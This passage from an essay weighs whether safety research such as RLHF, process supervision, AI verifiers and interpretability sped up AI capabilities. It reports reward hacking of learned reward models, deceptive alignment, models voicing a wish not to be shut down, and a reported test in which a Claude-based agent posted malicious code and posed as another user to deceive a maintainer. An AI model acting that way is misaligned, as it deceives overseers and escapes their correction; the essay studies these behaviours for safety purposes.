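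Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the way OpenAI presented it. OpenAI had trained it to talk to users directly and made it much easier to try. Many people had not realised how good models had become since GPT-3. Another participant stressed that the chat interface was convenient and free.

Users who had tried the earlier models gave conflicting reports. One had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small-scale Turing tests, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it was released. Another, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed the big improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, before OpenAI added the reinforcement learning step. The second report favours Christiano, but it doesn't show how much training on human judgements contributed, because text-davinci-002 also started from a newer base model.

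Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his work on early language models as well as on RLHF. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He called both guesses wild. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent, which is consistent with his estimate of a few days, since 0.3 per cent of three years is about three days. These figures describe one person's contribution, so they can't be compared directly with Habryka's figure for ChatGPT.

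Habryka worried about timelines, but he also thought that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race, that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI labs, and that regulation would become harder once both had committed to the race. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that a sudden series of AI breakthroughs might make the public more willing to regulate. By late 2026 there was a close race and a serious debate over regulation, so each had a point, though ChatGPT was only one of many causes.

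In a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT was harmful on balance because it accelerated AI, but much less harmful than a general speeding up of AI, since the world was now preparing much faster than before. If ChatGPT had not drawn so much attention, he expected that GPT-4 or its successor would have, leaving less time to react.

### Whether others would have done it anyway

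Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, the early research may have done little harm, because another team might soon have developed the same method. Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have used RLHF. He described John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3. He thought Schulman would have used RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have pursued RLHF if others had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

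Schulman later confirmed in an interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3. They had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions with the help of a web browser, and realised that users want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version should hold a conversation. Google had already published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA, so the idea of a chat assistant was not unique to the researchers who had developed RLHF.

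Patel also asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on answers written by people. Without reinforcement learning, he thought, they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs. His answer supports both Christiano's view that reinforcement learning was replaceable and Habryka's view that simple imitation would have been worse. The substitute Schulman described also still relies on people correcting a model's outputs.

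Habryka's best evidence was his claim that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own system for RLHF in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano's explanation was that the safety team had started before RLHF mattered much commercially, and that others would have taken it up once it did.

According to Habryka, however, Christiano had earlier argued that RLHF was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. Habryka acknowledged that he might be misremembering. If he was right, the industry had already overlooked the method's value once, which makes it harder to be confident that it would soon have noticed it.

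Christiano expected the public to discover how capable language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, if not before. Schulman says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so releasing ChatGPT probably brought the discovery forward by months, not years. But this estimate covers only the decision to release ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF. OpenAI used its existing instruction-following process, including reinforcement learning, for the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, so without RLHF, GPT-4 might have made less of an impression too.

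Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known to users as Sydney, seemed to offer a test when it came out in early 2023. It was often hostile and erratic. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, but the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training on conversations instead of RLHF. Habryka concluded that Sydney was what the next best alternative to RLHF could achieve after a few months' work, and called the result economically unviable.

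Christiano thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, whereas text-davinci-002 and an early version of LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney could search the web and that users were planting text online to influence it. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft relied on more supervised training.

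One participant suggested that supervised training might be nearly as good as RLHF at producing good answers but worse at preventing bad ones. This could explain how text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 got fairly similar scores on ordinary tasks even if RLHF made a large commercial difference, since a company may judge a chatbot by its worst replies. The explanation is plausible, but Sydney is weak evidence for it because Microsoft's training data, the web search and users' attacks may all have contributed to its behaviour.

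Developers later adopted direct preference optimization, which uses comparisons but not reinforcement learning. This suggests that the comparisons mattered more than the reinforcement learning. However, direct preference optimization grew out of RLHF, so it does not show that another group would have reached the same result independently.

Christiano told Patel in 2023 that his work on RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration", because he had expected it to happen eventually. This limits both his credit and his blame. One commenter on his post concluded that the work must then have been neutral. Christiano replied that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner and in a different way, and that by the commenter's reasoning scaling up language models would be neutral too. The net effect therefore depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive compared with how much sooner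 safety researchers made progress.

### What safety research gained

Christiano argues that researchers can hardly make progress on difficult alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions. Before RLHF worked, a researcher could warn that a model trained on human ratings might learn to deceive its raters, but nobody had built such a model, and existing models misbehaved in many simpler ways. Once researchers had a working system, they could look for this deception and see which older work they no longer needed. In Christiano's view, many earlier alignment proposals solved problems that RLHF also solves, and would have been needed only if human feedback had required too much data.

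More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. In iterated amplification, a person uses AI assistants to judge work that is too hard to judge alone, and developers train the next model on these judgements to be a better assistant. Both involve learning from judgements that take people a lot of time and effort.

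Christiano also values the practical experience of working on RLHF. He says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work, although some are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters. In Christiano's experience, people can build complicated systems in small steps. He fears that if the safety community avoided everything useful to industry, nobody in it would be able to put its ideas into practice.

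Christiano also gave a good reason to discount these benefits, which he called the most compelling argument he knew against the work having had much impact. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on a model the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the work that followed RLHF did not go well with GPT-3 and began to succeed only afterwards. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

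The earlier calculation defined C as the months of safety progress needed to make up for bringing powerful AI one month closer. If C is 10, three days of acceleration requires a month of progress across the whole field, and eight weeks requires about a year and a half. It is easy to believe that RLHF saved the field a month, but much harder to believe that it saved a year and a half if the follow-up methods had to wait for larger models anyway.

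Some critics think RLHF made the remaining problems harder to see. It trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, so bad behaviour that looks fine may remain while the symptoms that would have warned developers disappear. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train a model with weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic failures easier to produce, because it creates situations in which a model can gain by misleading the people who rate it, and that without it developers would have tried many cruder fixes for the same symptoms. This is a good answer for researchers but less reassuring about companies, which can release a model that looks well behaved without doing any of those experiments.

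Other critics would have preferred to rely on models that only predict text. They argued that such a model stays close to the world its text describes, while fine-tuning for approval changes it unpredictably and makes it behave more like an agent with goals. Christiano accepted that imitation is safer in one respect. An imitator will not deliberately do anything its demonstrator would not, but a model trained to get high ratings may find a creative and harmful way to get them.

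He was unconvinced by most of the other evidence. Many of the changes that critics blamed on RLHF also appear after supervised training. Critics cited Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which models trained with RLHF expressed a wish not to be shut down, but one participant pointed out that sufficiently large models without RLHF did much the same.

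Christiano thought that potentially the most powerful objection was that alignment based on human evaluation cannot work at all. If so, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF are not real, and RLHF may have distracted people from recognising this. He disagreed with the premise. The main danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but did not justify putting the probability at 90 per cent rather than 50. He also thought that almost all the arguments for failure apply only to AI above human level, and that nobody knew how far above.

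Later that year, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) catalogued the method's weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They distinguished problems that developers could reduce within RLHF, such as poor-quality feedback, from problems that call for a different approach. The second kind includes the problems that people cannot judge difficult tasks well and that a model can mislead them. These limitations still apply wherever developers cannot replace human ratings with automatic checks. The catalogue partly supports Christiano, since researchers learned about many of the faults by using the method. But finding the faults doesn't fix them, and critics can reasonably reply that companies deployed the method long before anyone had solutions.

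Christiano also wanted researchers to build small examples of dangerous failures, such as a weak AI that behaves well until it can overpower a weak overseer. A commenter compared this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Christiano replied that such an experiment would not make a real takeover more likely, and that it would persuade many machine learning researchers that stronger systems might do the same. For experiments with real risks, he favoured weighing those risks against the benefits, with some outside oversight because people tend to underestimate the dangers of their own work.

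More recent judgements of AI systems fit his description of RLHF as a basic solution. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. This is only weak support for RLHF, since Hubinger works for a company that makes such models and developers were using several other training methods by then.

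Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards an AI for getting a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. As an example, Christiano cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project, then posed as another user to persuade its maintainer that the code was acceptable.

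Nothing in these reports suggests that Christiano now regrets the research. He had expected difficulties with the basic method from the start. The incident with Claude doesn't show that human feedback in particular was to blame, since an agent can exploit either a human rater or an automatic check.

His view of the urgency has changed. In 2023 he told Patel that he saw about a 15 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030, and that alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of takeover before it sped up AI by a year. In November 2026 he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right about the timing, safety researchers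 have little time left to replace RLHF with something better, so starting early on its flaws was more valuable than it seemed in 2023, but any days or weeks by which RLHF brought powerful AI closer also did more harm.

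## Other safety work that fed into capabilities, and how researchers responded

Human feedback may not be typical of safety research, since few projects end up in a product as successful as ChatGPT. Supervising a model's reasoning, replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and interpretability are three other cases that help to test this. In each case, people used ideas that safety researchers also work on to make models more capable, but the evidence that safety research was the cause varies a lot.

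### Supervising each step of the reasoning

One approach to scalable oversight divides work that people cannot easily check into pieces small enough to judge. A person who cannot tell whether a long calculation ends in the right answer may still be able to check each line. Training a model on judgements of each step is called process supervision, while training it only on whether the final result is right is called outcome supervision.

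The safety argument for process supervision is that it rewards reasoning people have approved, whereas outcome supervision rewards anything that leads to an acceptable result, including bad reasoning and tricks that fool the grader. The approved reasoning should also be easier for people to follow.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models got a similar share of final answers right, but those trained with process supervision were less likely to reach them by incorrect reasoning. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, the process-supervised model was a Model B, with better safety and about the same capability.

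Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.77, while one with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 scores only 0.29, because a single bad step ruins the argument.

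To test the reward model, the researchers had another model write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark that Hendrycks had helped to create. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the results were:

| Method of choosing a solution | Correct |
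|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical sets, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision performed better at every dataset size.

This finding complicates the capabilities-externality test. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, as a photograph classifier does in careful research on anomaly detection, and only the detector of bad reasoning improved. But anyone with such a detector can use it to choose better answers, so the same number measures both safety and capability. The result of the test also depends on scale. Process supervision would have passed in 2022 but failed a year later, a difference Lightman and colleagues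 attribute mainly to the amount of supervision.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented its method as both setting a record in mathematics and benefiting alignment. It said the method had a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and suggested that this could lead more developers to adopt it. When somebody shared the announcement on LessWrong, a commenter objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and did not test the method for safety. The objection is fair, because the researchers never trained the problem-solving model against their reward model and so could not find out whether it would learn to exploit the reward model's scores.

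Others soon treated the method as a capability technique. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among ways to enhance a finished model, and puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8 per cent. But it was much less useful for large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites the OpenAI paper and lists process rewards among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right, and they concluded that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking. They rewarded outcomes when training R1 to reason. They still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

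Later experiments support the worry about reward hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against a reward model that had learned from labelled steps began writing empty or nonsensical answers that still scored highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards, and easier to exploit if developers specify them badly. Researchers still work with process rewards. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use them to credit the correct early steps of a failed solution, though they find the scores noisy.

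The same paper contains the safety argument and the mathematics results, so the link from safety research to capability is well documented in this case. The method's lasting effect is less certain, because DeepSeek built one of the most influential reasoning models of 2025 without process rewards. That also counts against OpenAI's hope that a negative alignment tax would ensure the method's adoption.

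### AI feedback and honest self-assessment

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself, this time with AI feedback. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, using mathematicians' scores as the standard.

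The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the second model. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by AI replaced the human experts entirely.

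The model that writes proofs had a fault of its own. When the researchers asked it to assess its work, it tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment,

provided that the answer follows the required format. The quality of the self-assessment depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's, and on whether the faults it reports are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why earns 0.24. If it claims the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

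With this training and a lot of computing power for each problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to admit its mistakes because a model that notices a mistake can fix it. Hendrycks and Woodside count honesty and calibration as safety goals. The DeepSeek team also used one AI system to check another's criticism, which is a standard idea in scalable oversight. But they give no safety motive and do not cite Lightman and colleagues, so nothing in their paper shows that their method came from safety research. If they developed it independently, the case supports Christiano's view that capabilities researchers will find such methods when they need them. It also suggests that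 safety researchers cannot keep honesty training separate from capabilities just by being careful about their own projects.

### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings in the hope of learning, for example, whether it is deceiving its users. The same knowledge could help someone design a better model. The best-known example is H3, an architecture that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

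Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each fragment of a text with those before it. The computation required grows with the square of the text's length, so a text eight times as long takes 64 times as much. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text so far. Their computation grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the text's length, so a text of 8,000 fragments takes only about ten times as much as one of 1,000. In 2022, state space models were still worse than Transformers at modelling language.

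Fu and colleagues used two small exercises to find out why. In one, the model must recall what followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Researchers at Anthropic had argued that the ability to do such exercises accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. They traced it to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copy what came next.

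Two existing state space designs, S4D and GSS, did badly on the exercises, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to remember and compare text fragments. They then measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next fragment, so lower is better.

| Design | Symbol exercise | Pairs exercise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
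| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 nearly closed the gap with the Transformer, which is good evidence that the exercises identified something important. The hybrid of H3 and attention did better than the Transformer, and a larger version generated text 2.4 times as fast. But the hybrid of GSS and attention did almost as well, even though GSS had done badly on both exercises. So most of the advantage over Transformers seems to come from combining the two kinds of layer, an idea that did not come from interpretability.

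Fu and colleagues also describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation attention requires, and much of H3's speed comes from a new way of using the processors. Interpretability contributed to H3 by helping them diagnose the problem and choose what to build, but it was only part of the cause.

Shortly after H3 appeared, Hendrycks told Christiano that he knew of no leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. Another participant in that exchange cited H3 as a sign of what might come. H3 does not contradict Hendrycks, because it was not a leading model; its largest version had 2.7 billion parameters. In *Interpretability externalities case study*, an online discussion of H3, one commenter knew of other advances that papers had credited to interpretability, but of none that had persisted as models grew. The commenter thought this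 was typical of attempts to build extra structure into neural networks, with a few exceptions such as attention.

That judgement may have come too early. Companies have since released much larger models that mix state space layers with attention, such as AI21 Labs' Jamba, though it is unclear how much the work on induction heads contributed to them. Hendrycks's statement was also about accuracy, while the main attraction of state space models is efficiency, which he lists as a general capability.

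### Robustness, which has stayed separate

Research on adversarial robustness has mostly not fed into capabilities. Training for robustness usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, so capabilities researchers have had little reason to use it.

Language models can also make large gains in capability without becoming more robust. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as its earlier assistant, V3. On a 2024 mathematics competition, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems and V3 solved 39.2 per cent. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that under jailbreak attacks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for V3. Adding a separate system to screen for risky content, which does not improve the model's mathematics, cut R1's rate to 4.3 per cent, mostly by refusing to answer.

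The comparison is imperfect, because the two models' training differed in more than reasoning. Robustness research can also have commercial value, as Christiano pointed out. Still, the contrast suggests that spillover is most likely from work such as human feedback, process supervision and AI verifiers. These all provide a better way to tell good outputs from bad ones, which developers can use to train a model or choose among its answers on almost any task. A filter for dangerous requests seems less likely to spill over because it recognises something much narrower.

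### Narrowing the target

A researcher whose project fails the test can look for a part of it that passes, such as training a model to be calibrated rather than more truthful in general. One commenter in the *Interpretability externalities case study* proposed narrowing interpretability research in a similar way. Anthropic's researchers had tried to understand Transformers in general, and most applications of their work were to capabilities. A smaller group had studied only what models value, which led to activation additions, which steer a model by adding to its internal activity.

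The commenter argued that any general finding will mostly serve capabilities, because capabilities work is easier and more people do it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because another way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, while a single workable approach to a harder problem like alignment could be worth a great deal. Others named more alignment methods that had come out of interpretability, including one inspired by a study of a model that played the board game Othello.

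Narrowing an investigation has a drawback even if the commenter is right, because a broad one can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Narrowing can also fail to prevent an externality, as *Representation Engineering* showed.

A more drastic version is to work on methods unlike those in leading models. Another participant suggested spectral methods, which analyse data using matrix mathematics and are easier to interpret than neural networks. The participant already preferred them for some cryptography problems, but did not know how to replace deep networks with them. A safe method that cannot compete has little effect on what companies build, unless governments restrict the alternatives.

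### Withholding results

Researchers can also do the work and keep it private. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to keep most of its new research private by default. This protected against misuse, but outsiders could not check the work or build on it.

H3 helped start a similar debate about interpretability in 2023, after AI safety researchers on Twitter became concerned that H3 was a capabilities advance. One interpretability researcher opposed restrictions, arguing that the field was far from dangerous, that a thriving academic community would be very valuable, and that significant barriers to sharing would badly damage it. The researcher also thought newcomers worried too much, since a first project is very unlikely to have any effect, good or bad, and saw drawing people away from capabilities work as a further benefit.

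The commenter who doubted that H3 mattered drew a more cautious conclusion. Few advances last, so each case provides little evidence about the danger, but a single one that did last could have a very large effect. This is a reason not to apply the same publication rule to every result. If researchers can recognise in advance the rare result that would make models much cheaper or more powerful, they can hold it back and still publish nearly everything else.

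Researchers may also have to decide how much of a result to release. OpenAI published all its step-by-step labels, PRM800K, hoping to encourage alignment research. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* still used the dataset in 2026, in experiments on training models to reason. Withholding the labels would have only partly held back other developers, because OpenAI's paper had already shown that the method worked. It would also have made it harder for safety researchers to study the method and the reward hacking that *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes.

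A company can keep a product private even when it publishes the research. Christiano praised Anthropic for training a conversational agent very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out, and for using it in research without attracting attention. By his account, Anthropic did this deliberately, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought critics should object to companies generating hype to gain an advantage, not to the safety research that makes their products viable.

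### Choosing who receives the work

A researcher can share results with selected people instead of publishing them or keeping them secret. One commenter worried that locating the optimization algorithms inside a neural network might greatly help capabilities as well as alignment, and wanted such findings to go only to alignment teams at the leading companies and to outside researchers who would not pass them on.

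Critch argues that safety depends on who uses the work, which is a reason to choose recipients carefully but also shows why choosing is difficult. He says progress in safety and alignment almost always shortens timelines, because companies quickly use any better way of making AI do what they want, both in products and in their own programming tools. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. An alignment team inside a company is therefore a risky recipient unless it can keep the findings from its colleagues. Anthropic applies a similar but brief separation to models by waiting 14 days before using a new one for capabilities research.

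Critch offers no general way to identify safe recipients. He wants researchers to think through how particular people would use their work, which takes knowledge of companies and politics that many technical researchers lack. He accepts that shortening timelines can sometimes make humanity safer. Restricting access also disadvantages researchers without connections to the chosen groups, who may never learn that a result exists.

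### Leaving frontier companies

Some researchers have concluded that they should avoid giving their safety work to their own employer. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026), Benton explained his decision to join METR, the organisation that later estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. He argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

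A month later, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, addressed everyone in that position in an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that a particular company or country must win the race because only it would behave responsibly. He also wrote that he had once dismissed warnings about his own research because he wanted to keep doing it.

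Bengio's alternative is work at places like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, so he was also recruiting for his own side. An organisation that builds AI systems can have capabilities externalities too. Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public.

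When a researcher leaves a company, it can no longer direct their work towards its products, but it can still read what they publish. Fu and colleagues learned about induction heads from a paper, and DeepSeek learned about process supervision the same way, without employing the people who had done the research. Someone who leaves a secretive company to publish openly could even spread a useful technique further. Researchers who leave also lose direct access to the systems they want to make safe. Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, and may not be free to publish all of it, as METR found at Anthropic.

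## Whether to advance capabilities on purpose when safety work needs them

Researchers can keep safety work from advancing capabilities by narrowing a project, withholding its results or leaving a company. But some now want to advance certain capabilities deliberately. They expect AI systems to do much of the safety research soon, and worry that these systems will become dangerous before they are good at the kinds of thinking that research requires.

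An older argument is that safety researchers need stronger models to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that the rest of the field would build them anyway. Newer proposals would use models as researchers, and their supporters doubt that companies will train the right skills by default. The 2022 reply therefore answers these proposals only if commercial training will produce those skills.

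### Handing over to weaker models sooner

The most detailed plan is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny published in February 2026. Deferring means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny think rushing this would be extremely risky and would much prefer more time. If time is short, they consider it safest to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Such systems are less likely to scheme than stronger ones, and people can check their work more easily. They may still be fast enough, since systems about as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast.

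Besides automating AI research, these systems would have to reason well about messy conceptual questions, anticipate safety problems and make strategic decisions with little feedback. Companies have less reason to train these skills, because products are easier to improve on tasks with quick, checkable results. If the skills lag behind, developers will have to wait for a more capable and more dangerous model before they can defer to it. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to be able to take over safety research earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. They accept that this may speed up AI in general somewhat.

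An invented timetable shows what they hope for and what could go wrong:

| Training | AI can do safety research | Dangerous milestone | Lead for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies do by default | month 30 | month 24 | −6 months |
| Targeted, with little spillover | month 20 | month 23 | +3 months |
| Targeted, with large spillover | month 18 | month 16 | −2 months |

With little spillover, safety researchers get capable AI help three months before the milestone, and everyone else loses one month of preparation. With large spillover, the lead still improves by four months, but the milestone arrives eight months early. People drafting laws or negotiating treaties lose all eight months, so this project could easily get a negative score under a rule that subtracts the harm from acceleration.

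Greenblatt and Stastny mostly recommend work on narrower skills, such as philosophy and good judgement. They say making AI more useful in general would clearly accelerate progress if it worked, and might make sense only late in the process, when no good alternatives remain. Their suggested methods include training on tasks that require conceptual skill but are easy to score, such as forecasting, and collecting a lot of human feedback.

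Greenblatt and Stastny also describe a serious difficulty with their plan. Some parts of safety research offer very little data, so an AI system might have to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. A system that could do this, and could also train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman at most things. They guess that deferring to AI does not require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident. If it does, any AI good enough to take over safety research may be too capable to be fairly safe.

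### Strategic judgement and a pause

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), the computer scientist Wei Dai suggests that AI systems with good enough strategic judgement might recognise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, is too dangerous. They could then help people arrange a worldwide pause.

Dai previously focused on making AI better at philosophy, so that aligned systems could help align the next generation, but he now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, provides little feedback, and people have to judge the answers. He still expects strategy to be easier to train, because its goal is clearer and it builds on lower-level planning skills that are already easier to train.

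This connection with ordinary planning also weakens the case for safety researchers to do the training. Two commenters expected strategic competence to improve with general capability whether or not anyone worked on it for safety. Another pointed out that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now but lack the power to coordinate the world. In that case, better advice would help only if powerful people were willing to follow it.

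Dai prefers his plan to one in which AI systems refuse to do capabilities research. A company would see such a refusal as a fault and could probably train it away. But his plan works only if the systems are aligned, and he warns that misaligned ones could use their improved judgement to take over more easily. One suggestion for reducing this danger is to build tools that help groups of people plan, so that people gain more of the added skill.

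### Philosophy and other questions without checkable answers

Researchers at Redwood have gone furthest with conceptual reasoning. This is reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can verify, so progress depends on argument. Philosophy is the standard example. Nguyen, a team member, told funders that the team wanted useful AI assistants as early as possible for its own research, which is largely conceptual. She expected better conceptual reasoning to help AI safety more than it helped capabilities.

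MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for research fellowship applicants, gives the team's selection rule. Oesterheld concedes that many of the skills safety research needs, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also make AI dangerous, and that companies already train them. He looks for useful skills that ordinary training will not improve much or may even damage, for example by teaching models to flatter their users.

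*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* raises the possibility that current training in mathematics and code destroys some of a model's philosophical ability. If so, a company could help by giving researchers a version saved earlier in training. That would have almost no capabilities externality, because it would require no new training.

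To measure progress, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests:

- LMCA, which makes up 60 per cent of the index, asks models to rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on subjects like decision theory and AI risk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.
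- ACCoRD, which makes up 20 per cent, tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model contradicts itself if it gives a 30 per cent chance to an AI treaty and a 40 per cent chance to an AI treaty with inspections.
- DTBench, which makes up the remaining 20 per cent, has 407 multiple-choice questions about choices in unusual situations, such as when somebody can accurately predict what the model will do.

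Experts do not fully agree with one another, so the researchers expect even an ideal rater to score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, the highest-scoring model tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the LMCA arguments, so a high score mostly means that a model agrees with her. Relying on one rater is less worrying because, when several experts rated the same argument, they agreed with each other much more than models agreed with the experts.

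Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about a year. The redundancy argument implies that safety researchers could leave this skill to the companies. But conceptual reasoning does not always improve with general ability. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but not on this index, and the same was true of the leading models from two other companies. Supporters of the work also want the skill to arrive sooner relative to dangerous abilities, and the upward trend does not show whether it will. Still, if LMCA is a good measure, they may have only about a year to make much difference to the skill it tests.

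### Shared weaknesses and lost time

In a 2026 online post, a critic of these proposals objected mainly that the same weaknesses hold AI back in both safety research and capabilities research. Current systems often judge evidence badly, handle vague conceptual questions poorly and become unreliable when there is no ground truth. Fixing any of these faults for the sake of safety would probably also make AI better at capabilities research.

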